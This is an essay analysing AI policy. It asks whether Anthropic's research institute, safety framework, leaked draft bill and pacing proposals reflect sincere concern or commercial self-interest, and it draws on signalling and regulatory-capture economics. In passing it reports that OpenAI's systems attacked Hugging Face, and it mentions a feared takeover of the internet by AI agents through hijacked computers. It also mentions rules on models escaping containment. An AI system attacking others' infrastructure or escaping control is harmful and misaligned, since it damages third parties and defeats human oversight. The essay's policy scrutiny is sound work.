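Much of this caution disappeared as the report spread. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", although the report had presented a pause as an option. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, use of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" surged on social media after the report came out. Experts had described this kind of agenda-setting in 2024, but here the company was drawing attention to a danger in its own work.

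Some academics doubted Anthropic's motives. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the report came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public. He quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the report was "a genuine call to slow down" and saw no chance of a slowdown. Anthropic did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about how a slowdown would work. The timing is a fair reason for suspicion but weak evidence of motive, since Anthropic was publishing something every few days.

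The report got a warmer reception in foreign policy circles. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein wrote that the company was right to issue the warning but had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. He also misreported one of the report's figures, writing that Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than eleven months earlier. The test had measured how much Claude could speed up a small program it was given, and Favaro and Clark had warned in a footnote against reading the result as a real-world gain. An aide who relied on Goldstein's summary would have misunderstood what the figure measured.

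#### How it reached Congress

How the report reached legislators is harder to trace. On the day the report appeared, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) said that Anthropic planned to engage lawmakers on the subject in the coming months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also linked to the Institute's work in his policy proposals, so the research reached officials at least partly through his advocacy.

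Three months later, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported little progress on AI bills in Congress, although Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced one to ban superintelligence. Within a week, warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity had alarmed members, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). This sequence suggests that personal warnings moved Congress more than the Institute's charts did, though the charts may have made some members readier to believe the warnings.

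Senators also heard about automated AI research from people with no company to promote. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, left partly so that he could speak more freely, and now runs a small nonprofit. On September 30 he told a subcommittee that AI was writing almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He guessed there was about a 50% chance that they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. He can't count the code inside a company he doesn't work for, so he has to rely partly on what companies publish or their staff tell him.

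A company can put a subject on the agenda without controlling what others then say about it. By November, critics were using the report's central idea against Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's statement *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

### The Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index reaches policy more slowly and through more people. Its figures come from millions of anonymised conversations with Claude. In June 2025 Anthropic (2025) built a wider programme around the data. It offered outside researchers grants of up to $50,000 and free use of its models, and asked for proposals on how governments should respond to AI's effects on work. It planned to invite those who wrote the best proposals to present them in Washington and London that autumn.

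This programme combined several routes to influence. A policymaker at one of these events could hear from a professor who was independent of Anthropic but had used its data and money. Anthropic had chosen the broad subject, the data and which proposals to present, even if the research was excellent and the professor recommended something Anthropic disliked. It would be better if an outside panel chose the speakers and each speaker began by saying who had paid for the work.

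The Anthropic Economic Index can show legislators how people are using AI sooner than official surveys can. However, it covers only Claude's users and, like OpenAI's conversation data, contains little about employers' plans. These limits would matter more if a law relied on it. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework sets out which policies look promising at different levels of disruption. If Congress tied extra unemployment benefits to the Index, a company that sells AI would control the measurement that determined when workers got help, so payroll records would be a safer trigger.

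### The Institute and the policy team

A legislator or aide could reasonably assume that the Institute's research came from the same department as the policy team's positions, such as a framework for laws on catastrophic risks and a paper on competition with China. In August 2026, Anthropic's policy page cited the Economic Index and the survey of 81,000 Claude users beside the company's legislative proposals. Teams in the Institute had produced the index and the survey, but the page did not name the Institute.

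The Institute, too, blurs the boundary between research and policy work. Favaro and Clark argued for a policy as well as reporting data, and promised that the Institute would help build the systems a credible pause would require. They named 17 people who had given feedback on the report but did not list their jobs, so readers cannot tell whether any were policy staff.

None of this shows that Anthropic chooses research to support its positions. The two may agree because the company based its positions on what its researchers found. Inferring a motive from the agreement alone repeats Stigler's mistake.

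The order of events would be better evidence. It would be hard to explain innocently if internal records showed that executives had settled on a position, that policy staff had then proposed a study to support it, and that managers had refused another study likely to undermine it. It would also be suspicious if researchers changed how they measured an outcome after seeing the first results, or if the company published only the favourable half of a study. Most of this evidence is private, which is one reason for an institute to publish a log of the studies its managers turned down.

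The Institute's footnote on the 127 moments weakened the case that Claude's research judgment was catching up with people's. A team that wanted only to support its warning could have left the footnote out, so its inclusion counts slightly in the Institute's favour. A stronger sign would be a finding that contradicted one of Anthropic's proposals and led the company to withdraw it.

### Depending on one supplier

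Governments would be worse off without this research. Before companies released internal data, a legislator who wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development had to rely mostly on public benchmarks, which measure what a model can do rather than what happens inside a company that uses it. Wei and colleagues are concerned about regulatory capture but consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators expertise and a view of what companies are doing.

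Legislators risk becoming dependent on a company for facts they cannot get elsewhere. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies for help, though these companies have their own interests. A company that publishes figures voluntarily can also stop when they become embarrassing, or change how it counts. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated that Claude wrote at least 90% of the company's code, while the Institute's figure was more than 80%. Both could be right, because the higher estimate included scripts and experimental code, but a legislator who saw that estimate first might have concluded that Claude's share was falling.

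Outside checks such as METR's November estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress make this dependence less risky, although METR also needed the company's permission to see the data. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, independent funding for research, and reporting requirements that let officials verify what industry tells them. A reporting law could require every frontier developer to report the same few measures, calculated the same way, such as the share of its production code that AI writes. Legislators could then compare companies, and a developer could no longer drop a figure when it became inconvenient.

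## When a company proposes rules that bind itself

A law requiring frontier developers to report on their own research would cost them money and might embarrass them. Some developers ask for such laws anyway, but this does not necessarily prove good faith. The case for treating it as proof is that companies avoid costs, so a company that supports a costly rule must be sincerely worried about the danger.

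A company that supports a rule that would bind it may be willing to lose money to protect the public, or it may have worked out that the rule would cost it nothing overall. If neither were true, it would oppose the rule.

### The two premises

The premise about cost is flawed because supporting a rule doesn't cost a company the same as obeying it. Suppose a testing rule would reduce a developer's yearly profit by $15 million, and the developer's endorsement would raise the bill's chance of passing from 10% to 12%. The expected cost of the endorsement is 2% of $15 million, or $300,000 a year, and good publicity could easily be worth more than that. If the bill has no chance of passing even with the endorsement, the expected cost is zero, however strict the bill is.

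Most companies avoid costs most of the time, but Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that closely held firms may have owners who will sacrifice returns for the greater welfare. Anthropic's founders hold a slim majority of the general shareholder votes, so they could do this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

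Responsible conduct can also benefit the company. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. This may well improve the industry. But Anthropic also gains scarce engineers, so a legislator who considered only what it gives up would overestimate its sacrifice.

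### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if nobody can verify it and lying carries no direct penalty, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a speaker who wants the same outcome as the listener can still reveal everything and be believed, but if their interests are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing useful. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when their interests are partly aligned, the speaker can credibly give only a rough answer.

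In a simple version of their model, a developer knows how dangerous its AI is on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator, who considers every level equally likely, wants the strictness of the rules to match the danger, but the developer wants them 10 points looser. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would report 10 points too low, so the regulator can't believe them. The developer can, however, credibly say whether the danger is below or above 70. The regulator would respond to "below" with a strictness of 35 and to "above" with 85, the middle of each range. At a danger of exactly 70, the developer wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from both. If the danger is lower, the strictness it wants is closer to 35, and if the danger is higher, closer to 85, so it has no reason to lie.

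If the developer wanted the rules at least 25 points looser, the regulator would learn nothing from its statements. More generally, Crawford and Sobel found that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. In this example, a warning of high danger is believable because it leads to stricter rules than the developer would like in most cases. A developer that profits from strict rules has the opposite bias, so the regulator should be wary of its warnings.

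A company can withhold research that outsiders can check, but it can't safely lie about it. An institute's published data can therefore support a proposal better than an executive's unverifiable statement of concern, provided that outsiders can test the data.

A costly signal is informative because an insincere actor would find it too expensive to send. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains the idea with job applicants. Less able workers produce output worth 1 and able workers produce output worth 2, but an employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Each unit of education costs less able workers 1 and able workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An able worker who studies keeps 1.25, more than the 1 they would earn without studying, while a less able worker who studies keeps only 0.5. Only the able workers therefore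 choose to study, so the employer can tell the two groups apart even if education teaches them nothing.

The signal works only because it is easier for able workers to acquire. If it were equally hard for everyone, Spence notes, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A strict safety rule could separate companies in a similar way. Suppose obeying it costs any developer 15, and a sincere developer considers the reduction in danger worth 20. The sincere developer would support the rule, while one that cares only about profit would oppose it. But a developer that already runs the required tests for its customers would spend little to comply, so its support would reveal little about its concern for anyone else.

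Reputation can also make a developer's claims somewhat more credible. Unlike a student, who usually looks for a first job only once, a developer deals with the same legislators year after year. If they catch it misleading them about one bill, they will trust it less on the next, so even the claims it doesn't back with action have some value.

### The odds of sincerity

A legislator can treat a proposal as evidence and revise the probability that the company is sincere. In this calculation, a sincere company would support the rule even at a loss because it expects the rule to reduce harm, and a self-serving company would support it only for its own gain. The rule for revising the odds is:

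*odds of sincerity after the proposal = odds before it × (chance that a sincere company would make it ÷ chance that a self-serving company would make it)*

Suppose a legislator starts with even odds that a company is sincere. If 80% of sincere companies would make the proposal but only 10% of self-serving ones would, the odds become 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If 60% of self-serving companies would make it instead of 10%, the odds are only 4 to 3, or 57%. A proposal can also count against the company. If its terms protect large companies so blatantly that only 30% of sincere companies would make it, against 60% of self-serving ones, the probability of sincerity falls to 33%.

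The starting odds matter just as much. With the ratio of 4 to 3, an admirer who began at 80% would end at about 84%, and a critic who began at 20% would end at 25%, so they could still disagree about the company even if they agreed about the proposal. Real companies also don't divide neatly into two types, because the person who drafts a proposal may be worried about the danger while the colleague who approves it is thinking about competitors.

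### How a burden can pay

A company can benefit from a rule that binds it if the rule hurts its competitors more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued that raising competitors' costs can be easier than driving them out with low prices, which requires losing money first in the hope of higher profits later. Higher costs make competitors reduce their output immediately, so the dominant company can raise its price or market share even if nobody goes out of business. The strategy is profitable if the price the company can charge for its existing output rises by more than its average cost. They gave the example of a mandatory product standard that excludes competitors and costs the dominant company almost nothing.

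Testing rules could put smaller competitors at a disadvantage because much of the cost of testing is the same for a small developer as for a large one. But compliance probably costs little compared with training a frontier model, so a company would have more reason to use such rules against a start-up that adapts existing models than against another frontier developer.

A company that profits from a rule may still need someone else to make the moral case for it. The economist Yandle joined the American government in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators about unnecessary costs. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled his surprise that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared his team would get rid of them. He compared these representatives to bootleggers, who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because the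 bans closed their legal competitors on Sundays. Baptists supported the same bans on moral grounds. Lee adds in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have been enough to pass the ban.

A company with an in-house institute can employ both the Baptists and the bootleggers. Its researchers, the Baptists, may honestly believe that a rule would save lives, and their reports may persuade legislators, while its executives, the bootleggers, back the same rule because it would hurt a competitor. The researchers' sincerity is not evidence of the executives' motives, so a legislator who met only the researchers would correctly judge them to be sincere but could still be wrong about why the company was paying for the campaign.

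A company can also profit from a rule by using it to prevent a stricter one. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that voluntarily cut pollution before the public decides whether to campaign for a law. Because campaigning is expensive, the companies need to cut only enough to make a campaign not worthwhile, which can be much less than a law would have required. If campaigning is so expensive that nobody would do it anyway, the companies have no reason to cut pollution at all.

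To test the idea, Maxwell and colleagues studied American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. They used membership of two conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation in each state. States with more members per head had lower releases for each dollar of goods shipped, after allowing for differences such as income and population, and for the possibility that pollution affected membership. The threat of regulation was probably not the only cause of the fall. Companies had to publish their releases from 1987, and some may have cleaned up because the figures embarrassed them or lowered their share price.

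Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the public's response more directly, in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter environmental rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. A joint pledge by all the leading AI developers could therefore delay a law more than a pledge by one of them, though it would also probably do more good.

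Maxwell and colleagues found conditions under which preventing a stricter law benefits both the public and the companies. The public gets cleaner air without paying for a campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays, which may be a serious drawback in a field that moves as fast as AI.

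### An example with two developers

Suppose a large developer earns 100 a year and a small one earns 10, and a proposed testing rule would cost each of them 15. The small developer can't afford that and will close unless the rule exempts it. If it closes, the large developer gains 20 from the small one's former customers. It earns more from them than the small developer did because its costs are lower and, with less competition, it can charge more.

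| What the rule does | Large developer's profit without the rule | With the rule | Gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both, and the small developer closes | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| Exempts the small developer | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| Exempts the small developer and prevents an even chance of a rule costing 60 | 70 | 85 | 15 |

The 70 in the last row is the average of 100 (if no other rule passes) and 40 (if the strict one does). The large developer pays 15 to comply in every row, but supporting the rule involves a sacrifice only in the middle row. The bill's text could be identical in the last two rows, so a legislator would need to know what else was likely to pass in order to tell them apart.

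If supporting the weak rule removes any chance of the strict one, the large developer is better off whenever that chance was above 25%, because a quarter of 60 is 15. Its support can also be worthwhile if it only lowers the chance. If the strict rule would replace the weak one, the developer is still better off as long as its support reduces the chance of the strict rule from a half to less than a third.

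Timing is weak evidence of a company's motives, even when it looks suspicious. Amodei published his principles for AI legislation in November 2026, when Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that they could push through a bill. A company hoping to prevent a stricter law would choose that moment, but so would one that sincerely wanted a strict law, because there is more point in proposing rules to legislators who might pass them.

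### Caution that no company can afford alone

A company can also want a rule because it would like to be more careful but would lose business if it slowed down alone. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, starts from a magazine report on why ice hockey players of the 1960s went without helmets. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. Yet players almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005). If everyone wears a helmet, all the players are safer and none is put at a disadvantage.

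AI developers could be in the same position. Suppose two large developers each earn 100. Being careful costs a developer 15, and if it is the only careful one, it also loses 20 in business to its faster competitor. But an accident at either company would cost both of them customers, so each company's care saves both companies 10. If only one is careful, it ends with 75 and its competitor with 130. If both are careful, each ends with 105. Each developer earns more by being careless whatever the other does, so neither will go first. A law that required both to be careful would raise each developer's earnings from 100 to 105.

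Neither developer in this example cares about the public, but a law would also benefit people outside the companies, who would suffer fewer accidents. Self-interest can therefore lead a company to support a rule that is good for everyone. Amodei (2026) describes this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning of a commercially driven "race to the bottom" and saying that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

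A company that proposes rules because it fears losing a race should ask for different things than a company with another motive. It should want strong enforcement against its closest competitors, since a rule they can evade is worse for it than no rule. A company trying to prevent a stricter law would prefer weak enforcement. A company that wants to remove small competitors should oppose exempting them, but one worried about a race has little reason to oppose an exemption for competitors too far behind to threaten it.

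The same coordination could hide a cartel. Developers spend enormous sums trying to overtake one another, and an agreement to slow down could save them money while their customers waited longer for better products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A company that is already ahead may have a further reason to want everyone to slow down, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal. The danger would be smaller if a public authority set the pace and the companies could not discuss prices or customers in their talks.

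### Sincerity and merit

A rule can be good or bad whether the company proposing it is sincere or selfish. We can work out whether helmets prevent head injuries without knowing why a hockey player voted for them. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself.

Legislators should first judge a rule on its merits, and often that is enough. If a bill requires developers to report serious accidents within three days, staff can check whether similar laws work in other industries. The company's motives would then matter only as a reason to look harder for loopholes. Even a selfish company's support is useful evidence that it can afford to comply, though not that smaller companies can.

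Sincerity matters more when legislators have to take the company's word for something only it knows, such as how long a safety test takes or how dangerous an unreleased model is. It also matters when a law leaves much to the company's judgment, for example by letting each developer write its own safety plan, because a self-serving company could comply fully with such a law without making anyone safer. It matters most when the company offers a voluntary promise instead of a law, because nobody could force it to keep the promise.

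### Five questions about a proposal

To judge a company's motives, which they can't observe, legislators can ask whether a self-serving company would have made the same proposal. The answers to the five questions below are often correlated, so it would be a mistake to treat each one as independent evidence.

1. Who is exempt? An exemption for small developers makes it less likely that the company is trying to remove them. But legislators should also check whether the definitions happen to leave out the company's own products, or include a competitor's cheaper way of doing business.

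2. What does the rule displace? The fair comparison is with the laws that would otherwise apply, including state laws, stricter bills that might pass and people's right to sue for harm. A federal rule that sets a minimum and lets states go further is harder to explain as an attempt to avoid stricter laws. Amodei's text, which Mowshowitz quotes, asks for a federal bill that is "primarily" such a minimum, so legislators would need to know the exceptions.

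3. Who enforces it? If nobody does, a sincere company still obeys and pays 15, while a self-serving one ignores the rule and pays nothing. Support is then cheaper for the self-serving company, the opposite of what a costly signal requires. An enforcer needs access to the company's records, penalties large enough to matter and a budget that the company can't cut.

4. Does the company act first? Following the rule before it becomes law costs money now, whether or not the bill passes. The fear of losing a race is a fair excuse for waiting on steps that would let competitors overtake it, but not for waiting on cheap ones. Early action can also be strategic. Innes and Sam (2008) list several possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts, including discouraging lobbying for tighter standards, provoking standards that hurt competitors and getting fewer inspections. Steps that are expensive and hard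 to reverse are therefore the best evidence.

5. Do the company's private drafts match its public position? The hockey players' secret votes were informative because nobody was watching. A company can likewise praise a bill in public while its lobbyists, or a trade association it pays for, ask a committee to remove the penalties. Legislative staff receive these requests, so they can compare them with the company's public statements, and a legislature could let everyone else do so by publishing them.

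## The developers' 2026 proposals examined

Two California bills provide the best record of what developers did when a binding law was close to passing. SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers to test their most expensive models for catastrophic dangers, be able to shut them down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in September 2025 he signed the milder SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

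| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it three weeks before he signed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and said such rules should be federal | Asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, then welcomed the signed law |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it, while trade groups it belongs to opposed it |
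| Meta | Opposed it, citing harm to openly released models | Lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch, then called it a positive step |

Anthropic asked legislators to remove from SB 1047 the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. They largely did, and Anthropic then gave the bill lukewarm approval. It supported SB 53 more firmly. In a reply to critics that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that the company had argued for a stronger law than the one that passed, when doing so was politically dangerous. The danger was real, since the White House disliked state AI laws, but SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic already did. OpenAI and Meta praised the law only after Newsom had signed it.

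### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, would require much more than SB 53 does. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that trains a large model but earns $50 million and spends $300 million would be exempt. A company with no revenue and a research budget of $2 billion would be covered, although SB 53's strictest duties would not apply to it because they depend on revenue.

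Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a system card with each major model and a risk report at least every six months. They would report serious incidents to the government within 15 days, which matches California's usual deadline but is much longer than the 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act.

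Under the framework, the public version of a risk report should let readers reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has all the developer's information. This is a demanding standard, and Anthropic's own August report was a borderline case because the public version was vaguer than the private one about how much AI was speeding up research.

Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review that covers whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A similar system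 led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report more honestly.

Finally, the government would have a way to block a dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted to go further than President Trump's executive order on AI and make testing mandatory. In one version of the framework, an agency could act if a developer had skipped an evaluation, used an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, Anthropic suggested several optional limits, such as requiring the agency to go to court.

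Under the framework, Congress should preempt state laws only if it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures, and only for the specific functions the federal law takes over. Complying with the federal law would not protect a developer from lawsuits. Amodei summarised the idea by saying that preemption should be "surgical".

These terms nearly rule out one selfish motive, driving out start-ups. They also fit poorly with a plan to replace strict state laws with a mild federal one. One would expect them from a company that is sincerely worried, or from one that wants to be more careful but fears losing business to less careful rivals.

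But the framework is weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than it looks. Anthropic already published safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, so a law requiring them would mostly burden competitors that published less. Anthropic would be more constrained by evaluators it could not choose and a government that could stop a release, but the document presents these measures as options. Agencies "could" assign evaluators, and policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model". Supporting a range of options commits a company to less than supporting a specific rule, because it can later back the mildest ones.

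### The leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison.

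| | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | The FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Published standards, with licensing, ratings and random assignment as possibilities | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; developers may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result | Also requires outside evaluators, but with standards or licensing |
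| Who can block a model | An agency, either directly or through a court | Only a federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Makes it easier to block a model than the draft does |
| Grounds for blocking | A significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Hashim does not compare the thresholds |
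| State laws | Override them only for a very strong federal regime, and narrowly | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides similar state laws, but lacks the ban on states suspending a model |

Under the June framework, the agency could act before a court had ruled if a catastrophe was imminent. Under the October draft, it could not block a model at all unless the risk was imminent. If an evaluator found that a model could guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous virus, but nobody had evidence that someone was trying, the risk would be significant and the agency could act on it under the framework. Under the draft, the developer's lawyers would have a good argument that the risk was not imminent.

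The protections against evaluator shopping also disappeared. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. This duty is useful only if the evaluator finds the risk. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". The ban on fees that depend on the result, like Apollo Research's similar rule, would leave developers free to switch evaluators.

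#### The court's role

Hashim's other main objection is that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case against a model in court, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model.

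Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a judge involved. The government had already punished the company during its dispute with the Pentagon, and officials who could easily block models could use that power against a developer they disliked for other reasons. Hashim himself sees the draft as the work of a company the executive branch has targeted. A court can protect both the public and the company from this kind of abuse.

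Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that officials should be able to take down a dangerous model before a court rules, because some AI disasters could be irreversible. He thinks they will do this anyway, citing their improvised action against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and would prefer a formal procedure that lets developers challenge a takedown quickly. The framework had contained a good compromise, a temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it within a set period.

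#### Rules that could not change

The draft would also leave only Congress able to strengthen the rules later. It would override state laws, and Hashim notes that it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view of how fast AI is changing, and with its framework, which recommended that an agency review the criteria for covered developers every year.

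Critics did like parts of the draft. Hashim thought it improved on FRONTIER in its provisions on companies' security, on models that escape containment and on the risks of automated AI research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz called the draft a variation on FRONTIER, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would displace so much state law, he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

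#### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics a few days later. He wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see how the framework might look as a bill, and that the draft left out some provisions Anthropic hoped to see in law. He promised to revise the section on preemption so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also explained that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation elsewhere. Those members may therefore insist on preemption in exchange for their votes, and a sincere company might agree to it. But negotiators usually start by asking for more than they expect to get, and this draft conceded preemption from the start.

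Cimino defended the requirement that courts apply "a meaningful standard" before halting a model, but accepted that the bar should not be so high that nobody could ever use the power. He said that Anthropic had copied the harm thresholds from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. The numbers match those in California's SB 53, but there they help define which risks a developer must assess and report, while in the draft they determine when the government can stop a model. A threshold that is sensible for requiring a report may be much too high for allowing the government to intervene.

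On December 7 Amodei went further than Cimino. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the draft, that the team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, and that the preemption language was too broad. He said Anthropic's position had not changed. His account is believable in a large company, but it fits poorly with the spokesperson's October statement that the bill represented the framework. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised draft since.

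No public document shows that the Anthropic Institute had a part in the bill. Cimino attributed the work to advocacy for the framework and described himself as head of federal affairs, and Amodei referred only to the company's team. Someone at the Institute may still have seen the draft, since Anthropic has not named the people who wrote it. The Institute's research did support the company's wider campaign. Amodei's September essay linked to the Institute's economic scenarios and its article on recursive self-improvement.

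The draft fits a selfish motive to prevent stricter laws, since a stronger federal bill already existed and the draft would also have overridden state laws. It also fits a selfish motive to protect Anthropic from a hostile government. Fear of losing a safety race explains the draft poorly, because it is weak on evaluators and enforcement. Careless drafting could explain the preemption clause, which Anthropic admitted was wrong, but it explains the provisions on evaluators, the court and the frozen rules less convincingly, because they all err in the same direction.

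### Amodei's two essays on pacing

While this draft was circulating, Amodei publicly made a much more ambitious proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. He argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

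His plan had three steps. Developers would let in embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic took the first step alone when it let in METR's staff. Cimino later said that the pacing ideas were too new to include in the draft bill.

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that other company heads quickly added their support, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Their agreement was useful, because a coordinated slowdown is impossible if the main competitors reject it. But a developer that says everyone should slow down together gives up nothing until the others agree to terms, and it can still object to whatever terms they propose.

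#### The November principles

The second essay, published at the end of November, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing more generally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, or even its training or use inside a company, if that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the essay's main passages.

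Anthropic's position had therefore moved back towards the framework, and in places beyond it. The October draft had no licensing requirement and allowed blocking only in an emergency. The essay also proposes a federal law that would mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as adding that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". These are only principles, and the October draft shows how much can change when a company turns its principles into a bill.

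The speed limit is the most original proposal. A developer with a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The rule's effect would depend largely on which model the new one is compared with. If it is compared with the best model from any developer, the rule would mainly restrain the leading company and let its competitors catch up, a real sacrifice for a leader like Anthropic. If it is compared with the same developer's previous model, all developers would slow down together and the leader would keep its lead.

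#### What Anthropic did first

Anthropic also took some steps before any law required them. It delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and promised to try a shorter waiting period of its own. Lifland, whose organisation forecasts AI progress, used a model of AI development to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

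| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| A 60 to 90-day wait, as proposed for all developers | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
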